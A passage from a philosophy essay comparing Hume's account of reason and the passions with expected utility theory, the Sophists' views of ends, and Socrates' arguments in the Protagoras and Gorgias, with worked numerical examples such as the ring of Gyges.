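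To represent Ana's preferences with a utility function, we have to give each outcome a single number that stays the same however someone describes the outcome to her and whatever else is on offer. The passions Hume describes are less stable. In the *Treatise* he says that a pleasure we know affects us more than one we admit is greater but cannot picture, because we form a livelier idea of the familiar one. Eloquence can strengthen a passion by describing its object more vividly, although the object stays the same. When Hume considers something he will do a year from now, he always resolves to prefer the greater good, but as the time approaches he feels a new inclination towards the nearer good.

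Hume's passions also do not always combine into a single verdict. He compares contrary passions to liquids. Passions with quite different objects are like liquids in separate bottles and do not affect each other. Passions with closely connected objects may destroy each other, like an acid and an alkali. Opposing views of the same object can produce passions that behave like oil and vinegar, which never fully mix. An expected utility calculation, by contrast, always adds an act's good and bad prospects into one total.

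Felt desires could still form a ranking. If ideas give desires their objects, as Cottrell argues, we could in principle measure how strongly each idea attracts Ana, and if those strengths stayed the same from one choice to the next, they would give us a consistent order. Hume's passions disrupt the ranking more because they arise in changeable ways than because they lack propositional content.

The lack of content matters for a different reason. It removes one obvious ground for *requiring* consistency. Anyone who holds two contradictory beliefs has made an error, because the beliefs cannot both be true, but two felt desires that pull in opposite directions do not contradict each other. A Humean psychologist could explain how each of the traveller's circular preferences arose, but would find no error of reason in her.

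McClennen's pragmatic test does not supply the missing error, because it shows at most that the traveller will do worse by her own standards. To conclude that she is irrational, we must also hold that knowingly doing worse by one's own standards is irrational. Hume denied this when he said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's acknowledged lesser good.

Expected utility theory is Humean in leaving final ends to the agent. Its coherence requirements are a later addition, and anyone who thinks rational people must satisfy them needs an argument that Hume did not provide. In Broome's terms, Hume is closer to the extreme Humean than to the moderate one. An economist can also use the theory to describe what people choose, without claiming that they ought to choose that way. Hume would not object to this in principle, but his psychology suggests that people will often fail to fit the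 description.

### Judging ends without reason

Tasset (2025), in *Humean Rationality*, argues that even if Hume had no instrumental theory of rationality, he had a richer one that covers ends as well as means. Tasset's main opponent is the political philosopher John Rawls, who read Hume as describing how people deliberate without saying how they ought to. But Rawls also found that, for Hume, deliberation does more than correct false beliefs. It can make a vague desire more definite, arrange for conflicting desires to be satisfied at different times, or settle which of two final ends matters more when a person cannot have both. Tasset thinks weighing ends this way is clearly a task for a substantive kind of reason.

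But Hume could accept that we weigh our ends and still deny that reason supplies the weights. Suppose a woman is torn between a career abroad and staying near her parents. On Hume's account, thinking hard can give her a fuller picture of each life, but her choice between them depends on her passions. Tasset quotes a passage from the *Enquiry* to show reason and sentiment working together, but in that passage Hume says that the "final sentence", or verdict, probably depends on "some internal sense or feeling". Tasset also argues that since Rawls treats the ranking of principles as normative in his own theory of justice, Rawls should treat ranking as normative in Hume's theory too. That does not follow, because a philosopher can describe how people rank their ends without endorsing any ranking.

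Tasset has better evidence in what Hume calls the judicious spectator. We naturally sympathise more with people close to us, but when we judge someone's character we correct for this by taking a general point of view that others can share. From there we can approve or disapprove of what a person wants, even if the person has no wish to change. The purely instrumental picture of Hume leaves out this standard for ends. The standard depends on a feeling, though, so it does not show that a person with bad ends is irrational.

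Tasset's treatment of Hume's "sensible knave" shows this. The knave generally keeps the rules of justice but breaks them when he can gain by it. Tasset says that we have no direct rational argument against him "because what he does is rational", and recommends institutions that punish knavery heavily enough to make it unprofitable. This is the sense of "rational" that Tasset wants to stop attributing to Hume. The punishments make knavery a worse means to the knave's ends without changing those ends. Tasset calls the theory of institutions built on this example post-Humean.

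Dorsey reaches a similar conclusion with a safer argument. Hume uses "reason" for the faculty that discovers facts, so when he says that no passion is contrary to reason, he means that no discovery of fact can show a passion to be mistaken. Other things may still count against a passion. Someone might think, for example, that preferring Pabst Blue Ribbon to Guinness is an error of taste, which reason has no part in detecting. Dorsey therefore criticises Millgram for moving from the claim that the faculty of reason is never practical to the claim that Hume recognised no reasons for action, in the modern sense of considerations that count in favour of doing something.

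Dorsey also argues that the general point of view creates obligations, so the knave ought to be just even if justice serves none of his desires. If that is right, Hume rejected the modern "Humean" theory of reasons as well as the modern definition of rationality. This claim is harder to establish than the point about the word "reason", because although Hume explains well why we disapprove of the knave, a critic can still ask why our disapproval should give the knave a reason to stop.

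### How "rational" changed its meaning

Dorsey's distinction between reason and reasons would have seemed strange to most of Hume's contemporaries. Schafer (2018), in *A Brief History of Rationality*, traces how the two became separate. He sets the story in an imaginary world called Atwater because the real history was less tidy.

This history begins with reason understood as a faculty, a power of the mind with its own function. To call something reasonable is to say that it accords with the proper working of this faculty. Schafer reads Hume's remark about actions in this sense, as a claim that reason by itself never gives grounds for or against an action.

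Philosophers had associated reason above all with certain knowledge, but the early study of probability then encouraged them to also count a belief as reasonable if it fitted incomplete evidence well. Hume contributed to this change by making probable reasoning the main work of reason. Mathematicians began to hope to reduce good sense to a calculus, although most Enlightenment writers still thought that applying any rule took judgement that no formula could replace.

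Many twentieth-century theorists, drawing on modern logic, probability theory, decision theory and early computer science, came to think that a finite set of exact rules could capture rationality, with no need for judgement. Schafer connects this with what the sociologist Max Weber called rationalisation, the spread of calculation and general rules through more and more of life. Eventually people rationalised the idea of rationality itself in the same way. The resulting rules no longer described the work of a faculty, and they didn't specify which ends are worth having. Some philosophers thought this notion of rationality was too thin to be much use for criticising anyone, so they began to speak instead of the reasons a person has, which is how reasons came to be separate from rationality.

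On the modern definition, Howard Hughes in his sealed room is rational if he pursues his ends efficiently and his preferences cohere. Hume thought there was no such test. He would have said that Hughes's way of life was neither reasonable nor unreasonable, though he could still have thought it miserable. Someone who reads Hume with the formal rules in mind will easily mistake his refusal to judge whether Hughes's way of life is reasonable for a judgement that it is.

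## What did the Sophists teach about reason and ends?

Ober (2022), in *The Greeks and the Rational*, argues that Athenian intellectuals worked out a theory of how people reason from ends to means in the mid-fifth century BCE, and that the Sophists taught their pupils to use it. Plato and Aristotle then added that a fully rational person must also have the right ends. Ober's history of choice theory therefore starts more than two thousand years before Hume, Rousseau and Condorcet, with whom choice theorists usually begin. If he is correct, people who contrast Hume with "the Greeks" are contrasting him only with Plato and Aristotle, and leaving out the Greeks who most resembled him.

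How closely the Sophists resemble Hume depends on where they thought ends come from. Hume traced ends to the passions and denied that reason could approve or condemn them. Showing that the Sophists sold training in how to get what one wants doesn't establish that they shared this view, because a teacher can sell such training and still hold firm views about what is worth wanting.

### What survives of their teaching

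The Sophists travelled from city to city to find pupils. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), they belonged to no organisation, founded no schools and shared no body of beliefs. Billings and Moore (2023), in *Thought*, find that the major Sophists were all interested in public speaking and how to teach it. Their lessons could be expensive. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates says he attended Prodicus's one-drachma lecture on the correct use of names because he couldn't afford the full course. That cost fifty drachmas, about fifty days' pay for a skilled craftsman.

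Nearly everything the Sophists wrote has disappeared. Fewer than ten authentic fragments of Protagoras remain. Most of our information comes from Plato, who took several of the Sophists seriously but wanted to show that the Athenians were wrong to count Socrates as one of them. Plato's characters may differ a good deal from the people they are named after. Thrasymachus was a real speaker and diplomat, but we know very little about his ideas. Nobody but Plato mentions Callicles, and Plato may have made him up. Two complete speeches by Gorgias survive, both defending figures from myth, but he wrote them to display his skill, so we can't assume he believed every premise in them.

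### Better, but no truer

In Plato's *Protagoras*, a young man called Hippocrates wants to make a name for himself in Athens, and Socrates takes him to see Protagoras. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), Protagoras offers to teach *euboulia*, or good deliberation. His pupils will learn to manage their households well and to speak and act effectively in the affairs of the city. Protagoras thus offers Hippocrates the means to achieve an ambition he already has. But he also promises to make his pupils good citizens, so he does not offer to serve every ambition equally.

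Protagoras also wrote that man is the measure of all things. Plato took this to mean that things are, for each person, as they seem to that person. If the wind feels cold to Ana and warm to Ben, it is cold for her and warm for him, and neither is wrong. If the same is true of good and bad, nobody can be mistaken about what is worth having. Ends are then as safe from criticism as they are in Hume, though for a different reason. Hume thought a desire cannot be true or false, whereas on this view every judgement about what is good is true for the person who makes it.

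In another dialogue, the *Theaetetus*, Socrates imagines how Protagoras, by then dead, would have answered the objection that this leaves a teacher with nothing to teach. Food tastes bitter to a sick man, and for him it is bitter. A doctor gives him a drug rather than showing him that he is wrong, and afterwards the same food tastes sweet. His new experience is better than the old one but no truer. A Sophist uses words as the doctor uses drugs, and a good public speaker can make beneficial things seem just to a city that used to think harmful things were just.

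On this account a speaker can change what people value for the better, but it is hard to say what makes the change an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Sophists gives the example of a city that ignores its obligations to other cities until someone persuades it that keeping treaties is in its long-term interest. This seems to require that the city's interest not depend on what the city believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Protagoras tries to reconcile the two ideas by calling him a pluralist, who thought that what is useful varies with circumstances. In the *Protagoras* he says that olive oil harms plants and the hair of most animals but is good for human hair, which makes usefulness relative to the creature without making it a matter of opinion.

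The doctor's case also makes the problem look easier than it is. The sick man already dislikes the taste of his food, so he can tell by his own standards that the drug has helped him. Citizens who are content with their city's harsh laws have no such complaint. If a speaker persuades them to hate those laws, they will approve of the change afterwards, but they would have approved just as much if he had persuaded them to adopt harsher ones. To call one of these changes better, Protagoras needs to judge them by at least one end that doesn't depend on what seems good to the citizens, either before or after the change.

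Protagoras may have thought he could give people a reason to be just. In a long speech in the *Protagoras*, he tells a story in which early humans had fire and technical skills but wronged one another whenever they gathered, so they scattered and began to die out. Zeus then gave all of them justice and a sense of shame. Few scholars think Protagoras believed in the divine gift, since he also wrote that he could not know whether gods exist. The story's point is that people cannot live together without these virtues. This gives everyone a reason to want a just city, but it gives an individual much less reason to be just when he can get away with injustice, because his injustice alone will not destroy the city.

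### Speech as a drug and the two motives

Gorgias also compared speech to a drug, but he was interested in its power to overwhelm people. His *Encomium of Helen* defends the woman whom Greek legend blamed for the Trojan War because she left her husband and went to Troy with Paris. Gorgias argues that she is not to blame, whether she went because the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, words persuaded her, or she fell in love. On persuasion, he says that just as different drugs draw different fluids out of the body, some speeches cause grief or fear, others give courage, and others bewitch the soul. He concludes that if Paris talked Helen into going, she was as helpless as if he had carried her off.

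So Helen can acquire a new end by listening to someone, but not by seeing a good reason for it. Hume could accept most of this, since he also thought that eloquence can strengthen a passion without changing any facts. But Gorgias does not say that all persuasion about ends works this way. His argument requires only that it could have worked this way on Helen.

In his other speech, the *Defence of Palamedes*, people seem much more calculating. Odysseus has accused Palamedes, a Greek commander at Troy, of selling the army to the enemy. Palamedes argues that he could not have done it and had no motive. He argues that treason would have brought him none of the things a traitor might hope to gain, including power, money, honour and safety. He would not have done it for money, for example, because he has enough, and only people who are slaves to their pleasures need a great deal. He says that people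 do everything either to gain something or to avoid a loss.

This last claim fits Ober's thesis well. A defendant needs premises that the jury will accept without argument, so Gorgias presumably expected his audience to find the claim obvious. It also has very little content, because Palamedes counts honour and helping one's friends as gains. It means only that people act for something they see as good for them, and leaves open whether they can be wrong about that.

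Plato's portrait of Gorgias comes closer to the instrumental view. In the dialogue named after him, Gorgias says that he teaches a technique of persuasion that people can use well or badly, like boxing. Another of Plato's characters reports that Gorgias laughed at people who claimed to teach excellence. But even if a skill is neutral, the ends it serves can still be open to criticism. A boxing coach may teach anyone who pays and still think it monstrous to use boxing to beat up one's father. Plato's Gorgias also agrees, when Socrates presses him, that he would teach a pupil right and wrong if the pupil did not already know them.

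### Taking ends from nature

Other Sophists, and some of the characters Plato associates with them, had a more definite account of what is worth having. Much fifth-century argument about morality contrasted *nomos*, which means both law and custom, with *phusis*, or nature. Both sides agreed that nature has real authority over how we should live. They disagreed about whether justice belongs to nature or is only a human invention.

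Antiphon's side of this argument survives in papyrus fragments of *On Truth*. Justice, he writes, means obeying the laws of one's city, and those laws often require people to do what is bad for them. Breaking a law harms a person only if someone finds out, while going against nature harms him whether or not anyone sees, because the harm follows from the act itself. A man therefore benefits most from justice if he respects the laws in front of witnesses and follows nature when he is alone.

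Antiphon adds that acting justly can be dangerous. A man who truthfully testifies that he saw a murder harms the murderer, who has never harmed him, and makes an enemy who may retaliate. Antiphon concludes that the witness acts unjustly as well as justly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Sophists objects that Antiphon confuses harming someone with wronging him, which seems right. But the danger to the witness is real, and Antiphon needs only that to show that acting justly can be bad for the person who does it.

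Scholars disagree about whether Antiphon was recommending secret lawbreaking or only describing the conflict between law and nature. Either way, he thinks that what helps or harms people depends on how human beings are made, not on what they happen to want. Someone who wanted something that would ruin his health would therefore be wrong about his own advantage, however calmly and consistently he wanted it.

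Thrasymachus, in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, also assumes that he knows what is good for people. He says that justice is the advantage of the stronger, because rulers make the laws for their own benefit and call obedience just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, he takes for granted that the goods in life are wealth, power and the pleasures they bring, and that one person can have more of them only if others have less. In his view, just people therefore serve someone else's interests at their own expense. He calls their justice "high-minded simplicity" and injustice good judgement, or *euboulia*, the same word Protagoras had used for what he promised to teach.

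Socrates points out that rulers sometimes make mistakes and pass laws that harm themselves. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler in the strict sense never does. We don't call someone a doctor because of the mistakes he makes with his patients, and likewise a ruler who misjudges his own interest is failing, at that moment, to exercise the craft of ruling. Unlike Hume, Thrasymachus therefore has a standard of expert choice that actual rulers can fail to meet. His standard also fixes the end as the ruler's own interest, so a ruler who made laws for the good of his subjects because he loved them would be a fool, even if he succeeded perfectly.

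Callicles goes further in Plato's *Gorgias*, where he says that the weak invented ordinary morality to restrain the strong, and that what is really just can be seen in nature, where beasts of prey take what they can. Knoll (2021), in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law*, reads him as an aristocratic thinker whose politics are closer to Plato's than most people suppose, except that his superior citizens would rule for their own advantage instead of the common good.

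Callicles also says that a superior person should let his appetites grow as large as possible and have enough courage and intelligence to serve them. This closely resembles Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions, but Callicles draws a conclusion from it that Hume's argument does not allow. When Socrates suggests that people who need nothing are happy, Callicles answers that stones and corpses would then be the happiest of all. By the instrumental standard, a man who has a few small desires and satisfies them all has done as well as anyone can. But Callicles believes such a man has wasted his life, because he thinks some desires are worth having and others are too feeble for a real man. Socrates later uses this sort of judgement against him by getting him to admit that some pleasures are better than others.

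Appeals to nature could also support peace and justice. In the *Protagoras*, the Sophist Hippias tells a gathering from different cities that they are kin by nature and strangers only by convention, so they ought not to quarrel. Protagoras thought that human beings need justice because of what they are. Each of these men seems to have used nature to support roughly what he already believed. Hume complained in the *Treatise* that writers on morality pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. His complaint applies to Callicles' appeal to lions as much as to the moralists of Hume's own day.

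### Heracles at the crossroads

In a story by Prodicus, a Sophist from Ceos, the young Heracles has to choose how to live. The original is lost, but Xenophon, an Athenian writer who had known Socrates, retells it in his *Memorabilia*. Heracles goes to a quiet place to think, and two women approach him. One, Vice, promises him every pleasure without work and says her friends call her Happiness. The other, Virtue, tells him that the gods give nothing good without effort.

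Much of Virtue's case is advice about means. She tells Heracles that he must honour the gods if he wants their favour, do good to his friends if he wants their love, and farm his land if he wants it to bear crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Sophists notes that both women appeal to pleasure, and that Virtue claims hers is more genuine and lasts longer. So the story could fit the instrumental view, with Heracles working out which of two routes leads to something he already wants.

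But Heracles is also choosing what kind of desires to have. Virtue says that Vice's followers eat before they are hungry and drink before they are thirsty, so they need fine cooks and expensive wines to enjoy anything. If Heracles follows Vice he will come to want such things, and if he follows Virtue he will want honour and enjoy plain food. He doesn't yet have either set of desires in full, so he can't decide by asking which life would satisfy the desires that come with it. He judges both lives by how happy they would make him. Prodicus therefore lets reasoning change many of a person's ends, but always for the sake of happiness, which nobody in the story questions. A Humean could accept this, as long as the wish for happiness is itself just a desire that Heracles happens to have.

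### Ober's folk theory

Ober believes that these thinkers shared a good deal despite their differences. He calls it a "folk theory" of practical reasoning. He does not mean that it was naive, but that it had no single author and that many people in an intellectual community knew and debated it. On this theory, Ober writes, we explain what people do by their desires and beliefs, and a rational person goes for whatever she believes is best for herself among the options she thinks she has. He lists four conditions:

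1. The agent ranks the possible outcomes.
2. Her beliefs about the situation do not contradict one another.
3. She chooses the best option available.
4. She acts on her choice.

Ana meets all four when she buys her train ticket, and so does Thrasymachus' tyrant when he fixes the laws. The list doesn't specify what the agent should rank highest. It is also a standard that people can fail to meet, and Ober stresses that the theory was meant to guide choices as well as explain them.

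Ober's favourite short statement of the theory comes from the *Memorabilia* (3.9.4). Someone asks Socrates whether people who know what they should do, and do the opposite, are wise but lack self-control. Socrates says that they aren't wise. He thinks everyone chooses, from what is available, "what they think is most advantageous to themselves", and then does it. Ober points out that this sentence contains a set of feasible options, a comparison between them, a belief about which is best, and an action based on that belief. Ober does not think Socrates meant to explain all human behaviour. The Greek word for "choose" suggests choosing in advance, so Socrates may be talking only about what people do when they stop to deliberate.

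The sentence is weaker evidence for a Sophist theory than it looks, because the speaker is Socrates rather than a Sophist. A recent scholarly edition of the Sophists' fragments does include it, on the grounds that Socrates was himself an unusual sort of Athenian Sophist. Ordinary Athenians did not all agree with the sentence either. In a footnote, Ober cites Rachana Kamtekar, who uses passages from Euripides' tragedies to argue that most people thought anger or laziness could make someone choose the worse option. Hume likewise said that people can prefer what they acknowledge to be their lesser good. Socrates' claim that nobody does this assumes a different psychology, in which belief about what is best controls what a person wants.

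A more serious difficulty is that Ober connects the word "advantageous" with the modern idea of utility. A utility function only represents what a person prefers, and she can't be wrong about her utilities in the way she can be wrong about her advantage. Xenophon's Socrates thinks people are often wrong about what is good for them, and he calls those who act badly unwise for this reason. If we replace "advantage" with "preference", they are no longer mistaken, and he has no reason to call them unwise.

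Ober recognizes a broad sense of advantage, in which an agent who most wants to help others gains an advantage when they do well, because her desire is satisfied. This sense rules out almost no end that a person might have. Thrasymachus and Antiphon needed a sense that rules out much more, because they meant that a just man really loses when he gives up money or safety for someone else, even if he wanted to do so. Their criticism of justice therefore does not leave ends entirely to the agent, since only the broad sense does that.

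### The ring of Gyges

The story of Gyges' ring shows this difference. Plato's brother Glaucon tells it in the second book of the *Republic* (359c–360d), where he takes up Thrasymachus' case so that Socrates will have to answer it properly. A shepherd serving the king of Lydia finds a gold ring on a corpse in a chasm opened by an earthquake. He discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards himself. He arranges to be sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

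We can write this as a decision with made-up numbers. Suppose the shepherd values staying a shepherd at 0, taking the throne and getting away with it at 10, and being captured and punished at −40. Without the ring, he has an even chance of being caught, so the expected utility of trying is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15, and he remains a shepherd. With the ring, he has no chance of being caught, so the expected utility of trying is 10, and he kills the king. He would do so at any risk of capture below 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40).

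The shepherd wanted the throne just as much before he found the ring. The ring changes only his chance of being punished, not his ends. Glaucon uses this to argue that most people value justice only as a means. They would like to wrong others but fear being wronged themselves, so they agree on laws that protect everybody. A person who no longer needs that protection has no reason to keep the agreement. The story thus provides a test for final ends. Something is a final end for a person if they would still want it even if it led to nothing else.

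Some people might pass the test. A second shepherd might want the throne and fear punishment as much as the first, but also hate the thought of murdering a man who trusts him. If this lowers the value of every outcome of the plot by 15, the figures are as follows.

| | Stay a shepherd | Plot without the ring | Plot with the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shepherd | 0 | −15 | 10 |
| Second shepherd | 0 | −30 | −5 |

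The second shepherd leaves the king alone whether or not he has the ring. Both men satisfy Ober's four conditions and maximise expected utility, so on the instrumental view neither is more rational. A government can't change what the first shepherd wants, but it can deter him by making capture more likely or punishment harsher. Tasset recommended the same approach for Hume's sensible knave.

Glaucon denies that anyone would act like the second shepherd. If a just man and an unjust man each had a ring, he says, both would behave the same way. This is a claim about human psychology, and the story gives no evidence for it. His next claim is about how people would judge a man who had the ring and refused to wrong anyone. Those who knew about it would privately think him a wretched fool, but would praise him in front of each other for fear of being wronged themselves.

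A consistent instrumentalist cannot call the second shepherd a fool, because he is not confused about his options and gets the result he most prefers. Calling him a fool implies that he ought to want the throne more or mind the murder less. Glaucon's onlookers are therefore judging his ends, by a standard of wealth and power that he does not share. They hold the same substantive view of ends as Thrasymachus.

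Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, describe Glaucon's challenge as the claim that Gyges has no reason to be just, since justice won't make him happier. Socrates replies that everyone always has a reason to be just, because nobody can live happily without justice. Glaucon and Socrates disagree about what happiness requires, but they agree that a person's reasons depend on happiness. Someone who thinks that reasons come from desires would say that whether the ring's finder has a reason to be just depends on what he wants.

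### Do the decision trees help?

Ober draws the shepherd's choice as a decision tree, and he analyses many other Greek stories with modern game theory. Roochnik (2023), in *Ways of Studying Practical Reason*, doubts that this makes the stories clearer. His main example is a debate in the Greek historian Herodotus, in which seven Persian conspirators decide whether their country should become a democracy, an oligarchy or a monarchy. Four of the seven choose monarchy, and Darius, who had argued for it, becomes king. Ober uses tables of possible preferences to show that a series of votes can give different results depending on their order, and suggests that Darius may have exploited this. Roochnik grants that this is possible but points out that Herodotus doesn't mention it. He thinks the pages of tables are worth less than one remark of Ober's about how the debate would have challenged Greek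 assumptions about Persia.

van Velthoven (2023), in *Review of Josiah Ober’s The Greeks and the Rational*, discusses the same passage and finds the analysis innovative, because it suggests that Herodotus saw how unreliable democratic procedures can be. He also defends Ober against some misreadings. Ober does not say that the Greeks were more rational than other people or that they were the first to discuss rationality, and he mentions similar traditions in China and India.

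Roochnik's complaint seems stronger for the Persian debate than for the shepherd's ring. Ober's tables for the debate add voting rounds and rankings that Herodotus never reports. The numbers in the ring example are also invented, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact size, and writing them down separates what the ring changes from what stays the same. They also make it easy to see that Glaucon assumes everyone has the same utility function. Roochnik would probably answer, correctly, that a careful reader could notice this without any numbers.

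Roochnik also has a broader objection, drawn from Aristotle. Aristotle holds that an educated person looks for only as much precision as a subject allows, and that ethics and politics do not allow the kind we expect from a mathematician. Roochnik thinks it significant that Ober devotes so few pages to Aristotle, who wrote the fullest Greek discussion of practical reason. Giving the most important dissenter so little space can make a theory of reasoning seem more widespread in Greece than it was.

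One of van Velthoven's criticisms bears more directly on the Sophists. He says that by reconstructing a single Greek discourse about rationality, Ober leaves little room for the variety of Greek thought. He would have liked more on Greek literature about household management and on richer ideas of rationality. For instance, the elderly businessman Cephalus in the *Republic* hopes to leave his sons a little more than he inherited, and this hope guides and limits his calculations. But van Velthoven thinks the most important shortcoming is that Ober often leaves the link between Greek ideas about rationality and Greek economic success tentative.

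### How close were the Sophists to Hume?

The Sophists differed too much to have had one theory of ends. Anderson (2024), in *Just Prospering?*, calls them a disparate set of intellectuals and sorts participants in the fifth-century debate about justice into two groups: the "Friends of Justice", who thought that a just life is the prudent and profitable one, and the "Moral Cynics", who thought that a person does better by being unjust selectively and intelligently. Protagoras and Prodicus fit most easily among the friends, and Thrasymachus among the cynics. Gorgias, at least in Plato's portrait, is hard to place because he mostly taught speaking and left the rest to his pupils.

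Anderson finds that both groups asked whether justice helps the just person to prosper. To prosper, or achieve *eudaimonia*, meant to live a life that anyone should be glad to live. Nobody on either side seems to have asked whether a person should want to prosper, so they treated the highest end as given, as Hume would. But they argued constantly about what prospering consists in, and Thrasymachus and Prodicus gave incompatible answers. If working out what a good life contains counts as reasoning about ends, the Sophists reasoned about ends a great deal.

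Hume would have said that Thrasymachus and Prodicus felt drawn to different lives, and that once they agreed on the facts about those lives, reason could not settle their argument. No surviving text shows a Sophist saying this. Hume's view rests on his theories of reason and of the passions, and what remains of the Sophists' work contains nothing like either. Protagoras comes closest with his claim that man is the measure of all things, but he protects people's ends by making all their judgements true for them, and then has to explain how experts can know better.

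Hume also believed in motives that Thrasymachus and Callicles left out, such as benevolence. In one of Hume's examples, a man ruins himself to spare a stranger. Thrasymachus would call him a simpleton. Callicles would add that the man had wasted his natural strength, or perhaps that he was weak by nature.

Ober's folk theory is in one way closer to modern choice theory than Hume's view is. Under the folk theory, people are less than rational if they do not choose the best available means, whereas Hume had no such rule. But the people who follow it in the Greek texts are usually trying to get what is good for them, and they can be wrong about what that is. In Ober's summary, Plato and Aristotle parted from the Sophists by adding that a truly rational agent also chooses her desires rationally. But if people could already misjudge their own advantage, Plato did not have to introduce a new standard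 for ends. He could accept advantage as the standard, as Thrasymachus did, and ask whether Thrasymachus was right about what is advantageous.

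## Why did Socrates and Plato hold that reason must know the good?

Socrates wrote nothing, so we know his arguments mainly from dialogues in which Plato makes him the main speaker. Many scholars think that the earlier ones, including the *Protagoras* and the *Gorgias*, are closer to the historical Socrates, while the *Republic* sets out Plato's own theory. In all three, Socrates starts from something his opponents already want, such as pleasure or power, and argues that they need to know what is good in order to live well. In the *Protagoras* people need this knowledge only to measure pleasures, but by the *Republic* they need it to decide what to aim at.

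### Measuring pleasures

In Plato's *Protagoras* (351b–358e), Socrates argues that people who say they knew what was best but were "overcome by pleasure" did not actually know it. He says most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about, a view that he and Protagoras both reject. Hume later described reason with the same image, but endorsed it.

Socrates begins by asking why these people call some pleasures bad. They would say that overindulgence in food, drink or sex leads to illness and poverty, which are painful and prevent other pleasures. They call surgery and military service good, although both hurt, because these lead to health, safety and wealth. Socrates thinks such people can name no end except pleasure and the absence of pain. For them, "good" and "pleasant" therefore mean the same thing, so he substitutes one word for the other.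 The claim that a man does what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him becomes the claim that he does it because good overcomes him. This sounds ridiculous, and Socrates says it can only mean that the man accepts a greater evil in return for a smaller good.

Socrates thinks that nobody would knowingly make that bargain, so the man must have misjudged the amounts. Pleasures and pains, like visible objects, seem larger when they are near than when they are far away. People need an art of measurement that gives the true sizes.

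Suppose staying late at a party will give Clara 10 units of pleasure, and the next day's hangover will give her 16 units of pain. Suppose also that each seems smaller the further off it is, with an apparent size equal to its true size divided by one plus the number of days until it comes.

| | Pleasure of staying | Pain of the hangover | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it looks a week before | 1.25 | 1.78 | −0.53 |
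| As it looks at the party | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| True size | 10 | 16 | −6 |

A week before the party, Clara plans to leave early. At the party, the pleasure is immediate and the hangover is a day away, so she stays. If she could measure both, she would see that staying leaves her 6 units worse off overall, and she would go home.

The measurement corrects Clara's estimate but doesn't change her end, since she wanted pleasure and freedom from pain all along. Hume could accept this, because her wish to stay depends on a false belief about the hangover. But he would not agree that the correction must change what she does. He thought people could prefer what they acknowledge to be their lesser good, and he noticed the same change of mind in himself as an event drew near. Socrates says that measurement would make the appearance powerless and bring the soul to rest, but Clara might know the true figures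 and still feel drawn to the party, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who has checked that it is straight.

Socrates also assumes that Clara wants the largest total of pleasure, regardless of when it comes. He imagines someone objecting that immediate pleasure is very different from later pleasure, and answers that they can differ only in how much pleasure or pain they contain. But Clara may measure everything correctly, including exactly how bad the hangover will be, and still care less about tomorrow than about tonight. To criticise her, Socrates would have to say that she ought to care equally about every part of her life, which is a claim about ends.

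Ober notes that scholars disagree about whether in this dialogue Socrates himself believes that pleasure is the good, and that Socrates rejects the idea elsewhere in Plato. Protagoras hesitates to say that pleasure is the good, and would rather call a pleasant life good only if its pleasures are honourable.

### What a tyrant wants

One of the best-known of these rejections is in Plato's *Gorgias*. Before it, Socrates argues about power with Polus, a young admirer of public speaking (466a–468e). Polus says that skilled speakers are as powerful as tyrants, because they can have anyone they like killed, robbed or banished. He finds it monstrous when Socrates answers that both have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do what seems best to them but not what they want.

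The argument starts with a patient who swallows nasty medicine to be healthy, not for its own sake, and a merchant who puts up with a dangerous voyage because he wants to be rich. Walking, sitting and sailing are neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them for the sake of something good. Polus agrees that the same is true of killing and banishing, which a tyrant does because he thinks he will be better off. If the tyrant turns out to be worse off, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted. Polus has also agreed that power is good for whoever has it, so he has to admit that this tyrant has no power.

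This description easily fits the woman who poured petrol into her glass, believing it was gin. She did what seemed best to her and did not get what she wanted. But Socrates also applies it to people who get exactly what they set out to get. Polus's example is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle and cousin and then drowning his seven-year-old half-brother in a well. Archelaus wanted the throne and got it. Socrates thinks doing wrong is the greatest of evils, so he calls Archelaus wretched, and on his account Archelaus did not do what he wanted.

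This follows only if Archelaus wanted the throne because he thought it would be good for him, and wanted whatever really is good for him more than he wanted the throne. A traveller who wants the fastest train to Leeds but asks for the wrong one is in that position. He will change his ticket if he is told which train is fastest. But Archelaus may want to be king whether or not it does him any good, and in that case Socrates has not identified any wish that the murders frustrated. Polus gives up this objection without argument when he agrees that people do all such things for the sake of the good.

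In decision theory, a person's utility function represents what seems best to her. If Socrates is right that people want what is actually good, someone could have coherent preferences, always choose the act with the highest expected utility, and still never do anything she wants.

### Irwin's comparison with Hume

Terence Irwin, a historian of ancient philosophy whom Ober quotes, says that the Socrates of the early dialogues agrees with Hume that reasoning moves us only through a desire we already have for some end. In Irwin's view, Socrates differs from Hume only in "rejecting desires independent of the final good". The examples of the medicine and the voyage fit this well, because reasoning finds the means and the wish for health or wealth supplies the motive.

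For Hume, one man's reasons may end in the wish to avoid pain and another's in revenge or love of his children, whereas for Socrates everyone's reasons end in the desire for their own happiness. Every other desire then depends on a belief that its object contributes to happiness, so an argument that removes the belief will also remove the desire. If an angry man is really convinced that revenge will not make him happy, he may still want it on Hume's view, but Irwin's Socrates thinks he will stop wanting it.

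But Irwin's "only" leaves out another disagreement. According to Ober, most scholars attribute two principles to the early Socrates. The psychological principle is that everyone treats their own happiness as the decisive consideration in all they do, and the rational principle is that reason requires them to. Hume accepted neither. If the psychological principle is true, nobody can break the rational one. People can then go wrong only by mistaking what happiness is or how to get it, which explains why Socrates traces bad conduct to ignorance.

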